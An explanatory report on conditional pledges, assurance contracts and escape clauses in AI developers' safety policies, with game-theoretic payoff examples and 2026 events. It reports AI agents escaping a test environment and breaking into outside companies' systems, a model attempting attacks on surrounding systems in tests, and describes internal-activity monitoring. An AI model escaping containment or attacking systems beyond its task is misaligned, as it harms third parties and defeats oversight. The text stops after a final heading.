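# Conditional pledges and assurance contracts for mutual restraint among AI developers

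## Why developers make restraint depend on their rivals

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. If it holds back a system it considers risky, it loses sales and perhaps its place in the market, while the lower risk benefits everyone, including competitors that release their own systems. A developer may therefore be willing to hold back only if its rivals do too.

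Conditional pledges are an attempt to use that willingness. A conditional pledge is a promise to act in a stated way if, and only if, a stated condition holds. Among AI developers, the condition is usually that the others hold back too. The idea moved from theory into company politics in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition acknowledging that no company can realistically slow down alone.

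### What holding back costs, and who gains

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes what a company gives up by being careful. Careful testing takes time and money, and safety requirements limit what a company can sell. The larger loss may be the first-mover advantage. A company that arrives first can keep its methods secret, win customers who are then reluctant to switch, and secure chips, data and researchers before they become scarce. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge that this advantage may not exist. Latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and enter a market that they understand better, and some studies find that entering late is profitable more often than entering early. If AI works that way, a company loses little by holding back, and most of the problem disappears.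 Their analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and so does the example that follows.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose five developers each have a risky system ready and must either hold it or release it. Holding lowers a developer's own payoff by 10, but it also reduces the shared risk, which raises the payoff of all five developers by 4 each. If *k* developers hold, each of them gets 4*k* − 10, and each developer that releases gets 4*k*.

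| Rivals that hold | Payoff from holding | Payoff from releasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

In every row, a developer gets 6 more by releasing than by holding. A developer that holds gives up 10 and gets 4 back, while its four rivals gain a total of 16. If all five therefore release, each ends up with 0, whereas each would get 10 if all held. Even when all five hold, each still has an incentive to release. A developer that releases alone raises its own payoff from 10 to 16 and lowers each rival's from 10 to 6.

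The table may overstate the benefit of lone restraint, since it assumes that a single developer holding back lowers everyone's risk. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disputed this in the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The company argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. It also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, though it looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but that doesn't make it wrong. If it is right, the first developer to hold back gives its rivals less than 4, or nothing.

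### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Game theorists call the situation in the table a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines a two-player form in which each player either cooperates or defects. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff *T* and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff *S*. Two cooperators each get the reward *R*, and two defectors each get the punishment *P*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two players who both see this defect and get *P*, although each prefers *R*. For one of the five developers, facing four rivals who all hold or all release, *T* is 16, *R* is 10, *P* is 0 and *S* is −6.

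In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If one hunter goes after the stag, the other gets more from joining in (*R*) than from leaving to catch a hare (*T*). The game has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither player gains by changing only its own choice. In one, both hunt stag, and in the other, both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first.

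The five-developer example becomes an assurance game if one dangerous release is enough to do all the damage, so that holding lowers the risk only when all five hold. Suppose that this lower risk is worth 20 to each developer and that, as before, each gives up 10 by holding. If everyone holds, each still gets 10. But a developer that releases while the other four hold now gets 0 instead of 16, because its own release destroys the benefit. A developer therefore has no reason to release if it expects all the others to hold. It would release only for fear that a rival will, since holding would then leave it with a loss of 10.

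According to Askell and colleagues, a developer should cooperate when its expected payoff from cooperating, given the probability *p* that the other side cooperates, exceeds its expected payoff from defecting. In the assurance version, the expected payoff is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) from holding and 0 from releasing, so the developer should hold if it thinks there is a better than even chance that all four rivals will hold. If the rivals decide independently, the developer needs more confidence in each one, about 84 percent, because 0.84⁴ is about one half.

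Under the original payoffs, again treating the four rivals as a block, holding is worth 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 6, and releasing is worth 16*p*. Releasing is worth 6 more at every value of *p*, so even certainty that the others will hold does not make holding the better choice. Developers in an assurance game need only good evidence that the others will hold, but in this prisoner's dilemma they also need something that lowers the payoff from releasing by more than 6.

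### Which game the developers are in

Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, and most people in the industry seem to talk about it that way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing to artificial general intelligence but rejects it, arguing that racing raises several risks and makes opponents more likely to race too.

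*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends largely on how costly the states think a catastrophe would be. When they rate the cost low and are nearly level in capability, the only stable outcome is a race, and these cases include the prisoner's dilemma. When they rate it higher, they can be in an assurance game, where both would rather pause together but each fears that the other will exploit its pause. If they rate it higher still, both pause without any agreement. In some other cases, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

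A model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is closer to the case of companies. Two profit-maximising firms each choose, at every moment, a speed of development between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at its own fixed speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race on from the point where capability and safety are level:

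- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing together pays both firms more than pacing together, so they have no shared wish to slow down.
- Between that cutoff and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is still an equilibrium and racing regardless of the rival is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.9 lies between them. At that hazard and the discount rate the two economists use, firms that start level earn 0.4 each per unit of initial profit if both slow down, and about 0.345 each if they race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival that races regardless earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. This is again an assurance game, because both firms do better if both slow down, but neither can reach that outcome by slowing down alone.

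The size of the risk can determine whether developers face a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a game in which unsafe development earned more in each round whatever the opponent did. Two unsafe players earned 2 each per round, while two safe players earned 1 each, so a single round posed no dilemma. Over a whole race, two players who always chose safety could expect 59 each, while two who never did could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping a final disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. A developer who puts the risk at 5 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent would disagree about whether there is a dilemma for a pledge to solve.

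Nobody has measured the payoffs of actual AI companies well enough to tell whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. It is prudent to design pledges for the prisoner's dilemma, because penalties for defection would also reassure companies in an assurance game. Reassurance alone would not stop a company that gains by defecting even when its rivals comply.

### Why the promise has to be conditional and binding

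Suppose one developer promises to hold back its system whatever the others do. This can work in a two-player assurance game, because the other player's best reply is to hold back too. In the five-developer prisoner's dilemma, the promise gives rivals no reason to follow. Each rival gets 4 from the promiser's restraint and still does 6 better by releasing than by holding back, which leaves the promiser at −6.

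Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use a two-player game in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* to show how making a commitment conditional changes the other player's incentives. Each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 1.5 and a lone cooperator −0.5. If one player commits unconditionally to cooperate, the other defects, because defecting yields 1.5 and cooperating only 1. If the first player instead commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other cooperates, because defecting now yields 0. Conditional commitments are more complex, however, and Dafoe and colleagues note that a party finds it much harder to bind itself to a pattern of responses than to a single act.

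With five developers, one conditional pledge is not enough. Suppose one developer binds itself to hold if and only if the other four do. Each of those four, expecting the other three to hold, gets 10 by holding and 12 by releasing, because only the pledged developer releases in response. If two developers instead bind themselves to hold if and only if the three without a pledge all hold, a release by one of the three leaves only two holders and gives the releaser 8, so holding at 10 is better. The three still have to trust one another, because one that holds while the other two release gets −6. The two pledges have turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. When four developers have pledged, the fifth gets 10 by holding and 0 by releasing.

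This arithmetic assumes that the pledges bind. David Hume described what happens when they don't, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and each could use the other's help. The one whose corn ripens later expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is in, so he doesn't offer any, and both lose their crops. A developer that has merely announced it will hold if the others do is in the neighbour's position. Even if it was sincere when it made the announcement, once the four others have held, it can keep its word and get 10 or break it and get 16.

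A developer that breaks its pledge therefore has to lose more than 6. The loss could come from damages under a contract, a forfeited deposit, a lost reputation or retaliation. When the same players interact repeatedly, the threat to stop cooperating can deter each of them from breaking a pledge. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing in their model if both firms pace until either one departs, then race forever. But retaliation only works if the rival notices the departure in time.

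### Release, internal use and training

What a rival can notice depends on what the developer has promised to restrain. The five-developer example concerns release, meaning access for customers or the public. A developer can also refrain from using a system internally, or slow or stop the training of more capable systems. It can do one of these without the others. Axios reported that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, and that by June Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. A developer that withholds a model from customers but uses it to build the next one gives up revenue but loses little ground to its rivals. OpenAI went further for a time that summer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into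 outside companies' systems.

Outsiders see a release at once but may not see internal use or training for months. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a lag *L* before a firm's progress becomes visible. If a firm secretly goes at full speed while its rival keeps to the pace of safety research, it builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone can respond, where *g* is the pace of safety research as a fraction of full speed. With a lag of six months and *g* = 0.5, the lead is three months of full-speed development, and the firm keeps it even if the rival then races too. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms will keep to the slower pace only if the lag is short enough. A pledge about releases is the easiest to check, but it leaves a developer free to keep racing in private.

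### Four devices and three tests

Four devices are meant to strengthen a bare promise of restraint. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to apply a safeguard, or to stop, if its own model shows a stated dangerous capability. An assurance contract is a pledge that binds nobody until a stated number or set of developers has signed, and then binds all who signed, so no developer risks being the only one to show restraint. Money can back either of these. A developer can place a bond in escrow with a neutral party and lose the bond if it breaks the pledge, or those who signed can be paid if too few others join. An adjudicator is an outside body that declares when a condition has been met, when a developer has broken its pledge, and when the period of restraint is over.

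The same three tests apply to each device: whether developers will sign, whether they will comply once bound, and whether the pledge helps if some never sign. A developer that expects the others to hold anyway would rather stay outside and collect the benefit. In the example, a signatory whose four rivals are holding can still gain 6 by releasing, unless the device takes at least that much away. Whether the pledge helps without full participation depends on how the danger works. If each system held back removes part of the risk, four developers that hold while a fifth releases still get 6 each, which is better than nothing, though the outsider gets 16. If one release is enough to do all the damage, the same four lose 10 each.

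## If-then commitments in developers' safety policies, and the clauses that release them

Basic if-then commitments tie a developer's restraint only to what its own model can do. But several leading developers have added clauses about rivals to their safety policies. Some of these clauses require restraint when rivals are careful too. Others are escape clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival goes ahead without comparable ones.

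### The parts of a commitment

A complete if-then commitment names a capability, a test that can detect it, a safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard isn't ready in time. A developer that leaves out the consequence has promised to work on safety but not to restrain itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model, even one it never plans to release.

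A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

To detect this, OpenAI runs automated tests with indicative scores set in advance, and can add deeper studies by experts. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

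OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would make a Critical model safe enough, so it promised to halt further development until it had specified the standards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted this gap and concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

### What happened when a model reached the threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of another unreleased model breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

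OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed development. It paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It introduced monitoring that checks a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it generates. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the flagged activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

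On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the threshold. In one test, the model had to exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers, and it also found and used two that nobody had reported. In another, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56 percent of cases, and Astra in none. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber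 abilities to a small group of testers at first.

The commitment seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI delayed both training and release, but it is hard to tell how much, because the Hugging Face break-in alone might have led to a pause. In practice, the halt was narrower than promised. After the two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it declared the threshold crossed only when it was also ready to declare the safeguards sufficient. The wording arguably allows this, because development must halt only until OpenAI has specified the standards, and OpenAI decides what they are.

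In 2025, OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still planning that revision in August 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

### From a promise to pause to clauses about rivals

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made a similar promise. Each agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose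 risk it could not keep below them. That September, Holden Karnofsky set out the general case for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment.

Exceptions for rivals' conduct appeared early and then widened. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, a footnote in the policy covered the much more ordinary case of another developer passing a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and posing a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its own contribution to the risk would be small.

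OpenAI put its version in the main text in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a capability area if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

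Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside the escape clause, because the baseline risk from other companies' models is one of the factors the Safety Advisory Group considers when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't specify how much weight this factor should get or apply the escape clause's conditions to it. If a rival's release makes the group more willing to accept a given safeguard, OpenAI may never have to announce that it has relaxed anything.

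Google DeepMind and Meta took rivals into account differently. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, applied a test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. That test can release Meta from its commitments, because its model no longer uniquely enables an outcome once a rival has released a model that enables the same one.

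### What Anthropic now promises to do alone

The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explicitly declines to promise to carry out the second list alone.

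The lists differ most for the most powerful models. In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose AI can automate AI research be able to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a top-tier state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports on the risks. It could complete all of these substantial measures and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

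An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. Its two promises of delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The July revision clarified that progress itself must speed up, so the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

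| Policy | What rivals do | What the developer promises or permits itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Will delay until it has a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |
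| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | May relax its own, but must remain more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others don't adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own |
| Meta, 2025 | A rival's model already enables the same harm | May no longer count its own model as uniquely dangerous |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a rival with weak safeguards is ahead or close behind, which is when the pressure to race is likely to be greatest. Its promise to match its rivals depends on all of them, so one careless rival cancels it. Anthropic could still pause in such a case, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

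The two companies also handle uncertainty in opposite ways. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force unless it can rigorously confirm that a rival has gone ahead without them. If each company thought there was a 60 percent chance that a rival's safeguards were adequate, then, taken literally, Anthropic's policy would not require it to match the rival, and OpenAI's would not allow it to relax its own safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

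### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, contains an older promise with the opposite effect, under which a rival's progress would trigger restraint. In the text, reproduced by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

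The Charter's promise goes well beyond matching a rival's safeguards, since OpenAI would stop competing altogether. But the promise is very hard to apply, because the Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements and names nobody to judge a rival's values or chances of success. If OpenAI put a rival's chance of success at 45 percent, it would have no reason to stop, but at 55 percent it would. And if two developers adopted the clause and each thought the other was about to succeed, each would have to stop and help the other.

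Euronews (2026) noted that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't include a promise to step aside.

### What one release can do to the others

Suppose five developers each have an escape clause that lets them relax their safeguards once any other developer has done so. Suppose each also has a 10 percent chance, over a year, of releasing a dangerous system without adequate safeguards for reasons of its own. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Without escape clauses, an average of 4.5 developers would still have their safeguards in place at the end of the year. If every developer uses its escape clause at the first opportunity, either all five keep their safeguards or none does, and the average falls to just under three.

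OpenAI's conditions would limit the damage by requiring the company to remain more protective than the rival that triggered the clause. Safeguards could still fall almost to the level of the first careless release, which the least careful developer would have set.

The condition about overall risk may also constrain developers less than it appears to. Suppose there are five developers, the first unsafe release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 2 to 20 percent, and each further developer that relaxes its safeguards adds 2 percentage points. Each of the remaining four could argue that going from 20 to 22 percent is not a meaningful increase, but if all four act on that argument, the risk reaches 28 percent. OpenAI's framework requires the company to assess the effect of its own adjustment, but gives no method for counting similar adjustments that other companies may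 be making.

In principle, the threat of everyone relaxing could stop the first developer from doing so. In the five-developer example from the previous section, a developer that releases while the other four hold back gets 16, compared with 10 if all five hold back. If the other four then release too, it gets 0. Suppose these are payoffs per year and the other four all respond at the same moment. Over a single year, the first developer is no better off releasing if the others respond within seven and a half months, because 16 × 7.5/12 is 10.

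An escape clause is a poor deterrent, however. A deterrent works best when rivals expect a prompt and certain response, but OpenAI has said only that it may respond, after rigorous confirmation. A threat to relax safeguards also won't deter a developer that doubts the danger or expects to keep the customers it wins before OpenAI responds. The clause is better understood as protection for the company that adopts it than as a penalty for rivals.

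### Whether holding firm would help

The main defence of these clauses is that restraint may achieve little if no other developer matches it. Anthropic gave this as its reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. The strength of the argument depends on the kind of danger.

The case for releasing a developer from its commitments when a competitor lacks similar safeguards is strongest for misuse of models that are already on the market. If one developer sells unrestricted access to a model that can break into hospital computer systems, a criminal has little reason to try to get around the safeguards on another company's model. This holds only if the two models are about equally capable and equally easy to get. If the better-protected model is more capable, its safeguards still prevent attacks that the weaker model could not carry out.

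The argument is much weaker when a developer's own model is the threat. The break-in at Hugging Face came from a model inside OpenAI, and another company's poor security would not have made it any less harmful. Suppose two developers each run an independent 5 percent risk that their AI agents will escape and cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.75 percent. If one developer stops, it falls to 5 percent, even though the other carries on as before. The same reasoning applies to monitoring during training, which a company could drop to match a careless rival, saving the extra 20 percent in computing costs. OpenAI's escape clause applies to a whole capability area, such as cybersecurity, without separating criminals' misuse of a model from attacks a model makes on its own initiative.

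Developers sometimes hold back without any assurance from their rivals. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson 2026) puts the delay at six weeks. That is a far smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, so it doesn't refute the worry about acting alone, but it suggests that a developer can accept some restraint before it needs to know what the others will do.

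### Whether an honest exit is better than a broken promise

Another defence of these clauses is that a company should not promise what it won't do. If it would abandon its safeguards once a rival raced ahead, everyone is better off knowing this in advance. Rivals can then plan for it, and governments have no excuse for treating a voluntary policy as a guarantee.

Recent changes to Anthropic's policy give this defence some support. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the company for abandoning many earlier commitments, including a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He reported that Karnofsky, whose Carnegie paper had argued for if-then commitments, advocated the change. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to rely on specific commitments and prefers aspirational goals. If even a leading proponent thinks that companies promised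 too much, narrower promises with stated exceptions may last longer.

Disclosing an exit clause doesn't make the rest of a developer's promise strong enough for a rival to rely on. A developer deciding whether to hold back wants to know what the others will do when holding back puts them at a disadvantage. If their policies let them relax their commitments at that point, the policies provide little of the assurance it needs.

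A company can also avoid the conditions on an escape clause by rewriting the whole policy, which makes those conditions matter much less. Anthropic's policy had a footnote about careless rivals, with conditions attached, but in February 2026 the company rewrote the policy instead of using the footnote. It made the change even though, by its own account, no developer had yet been left pausing alone while others raced ahead. Under the current rules, its board can approve a further change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so a competitor relying on the old one could get no advance notice.

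### Who decides, and whether anyone has used a clause

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide. If they want to go ahead largely because other developers' systems already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. In that case, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe how the comparison affected the decision.

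This prevents the people with the most to gain from a release from deciding alone, though the check remains within one company. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not cover whether it made the right decision.

OpenAI's clause depends on whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", but the framework includes no measure of this, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. For example, a rival might have the same clause and a model as capable as Astra that refuses 97 percent of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The rival could argue that Astra lacks comparable safeguards because it lets through 8.5 percent, nearly three times as many as the rival's own model. OpenAI could reply that its monitoring and restricted access make up the difference. Each company would be judging a competitor from public evidence,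 with a commercial interest in the answer.

Neither company could use such a clause to avoid its legal obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals separately with those obligations, including the ones under the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires, and OpenAI can relax only those voluntary practices.

No developer is publicly known to have invoked an escape clause. OpenAI would have to announce that it was invoking its own, and when it faced an expensive new threshold in August 2026, it tightened its safeguards. Outsiders would find it harder to notice if a rival's conduct had influenced OpenAI's view of which safeguards are sufficient.

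## Offers made in 2026 to slow down if rivals do

In 2026, the heads of several frontier developers talked about slowing down if their rivals did too. This is the opposite of an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has been careless. Some of the leaders' statements were conditional offers of this kind, and others asked governments to act. Anthropic also took several steps regardless of what its rivals did. A binding pledge would go further than any of these, because a developer that broke it would lose something it had put at risk.

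### From Davos to the employees' statement

In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei discussed slowing AI development on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos, but neither promised to do anything. Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace might be better for the world but would take coordination. Amodei also wanted more time. He thought an enforceable agreement with America's geopolitical rivals would be very hard to reach, but he was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if their companies were the only two competing.

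On 4 June, the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research arm, published an essay that came closer to an offer. The institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. However, "would expect to" is a forecast of what the company will decide, and most of the terms are left open. For example, the statement does not specify whether Anthropic would slow down if three of its four closest rivals did and the fourth did not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company revised the following month, does contain a promise to match rivals' safety measures, but not their pace.

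The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July and now has 1,386 signatories who work at frontier AI companies. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say nobody can yet deliberately slow development across the whole frontier, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to make that possible.

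The statement is a request to a government and commits neither the companies nor the signatories to anything. The 1,386 employees who signed could have agreed to stop certain work once enough colleagues agreed to do the same. Some signatories wanted the companies to go further. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, and that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

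Common knowledge means everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In an assurance game, a public list of names from competing companies can reduce each developer's fear that the others will release, but it does much less in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

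Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm this, not halting training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. But he argued that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

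His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check what a company is doing but doesn't slow development. The second step would, but Amodei wrote that parts of it were legally difficult and would need government support, a reference to problems such as antitrust law. He didn't specify a speed for this step, how many companies had to agree, or a date.

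Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all agreed to the idea within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described the developers' agreement as rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

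It isn't clear what a rival commits to by agreeing to this plan. A company can let in evaluators immediately, but limits on progress depend on competitors and governments. A chief executive who supports all three steps may therefore not have to change the pace of his own company's research until someone else acts. Four leaders who support the plan on those terms can wait for one another indefinitely.

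### The accord signed at the White House

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed a common document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

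The two-page accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment, and guard against models hacking into systems.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
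- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted the measures whether or not a government later writes them into law, and Mascellino mentions no condition about rivals. The terms don't require any company to slow down, which may be why Huang could sign the accord after dissenting from Amodei's proposal.

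The accord created no new legal requirements, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord showed that the leading American developers could sign the same text within weeks, with a government as host. Their regular meetings might one day be used to negotiate the pace of development, within the limits of antitrust law. But the text they signed concerns how a company supervises itself while it competes.

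### What Anthropic did without waiting

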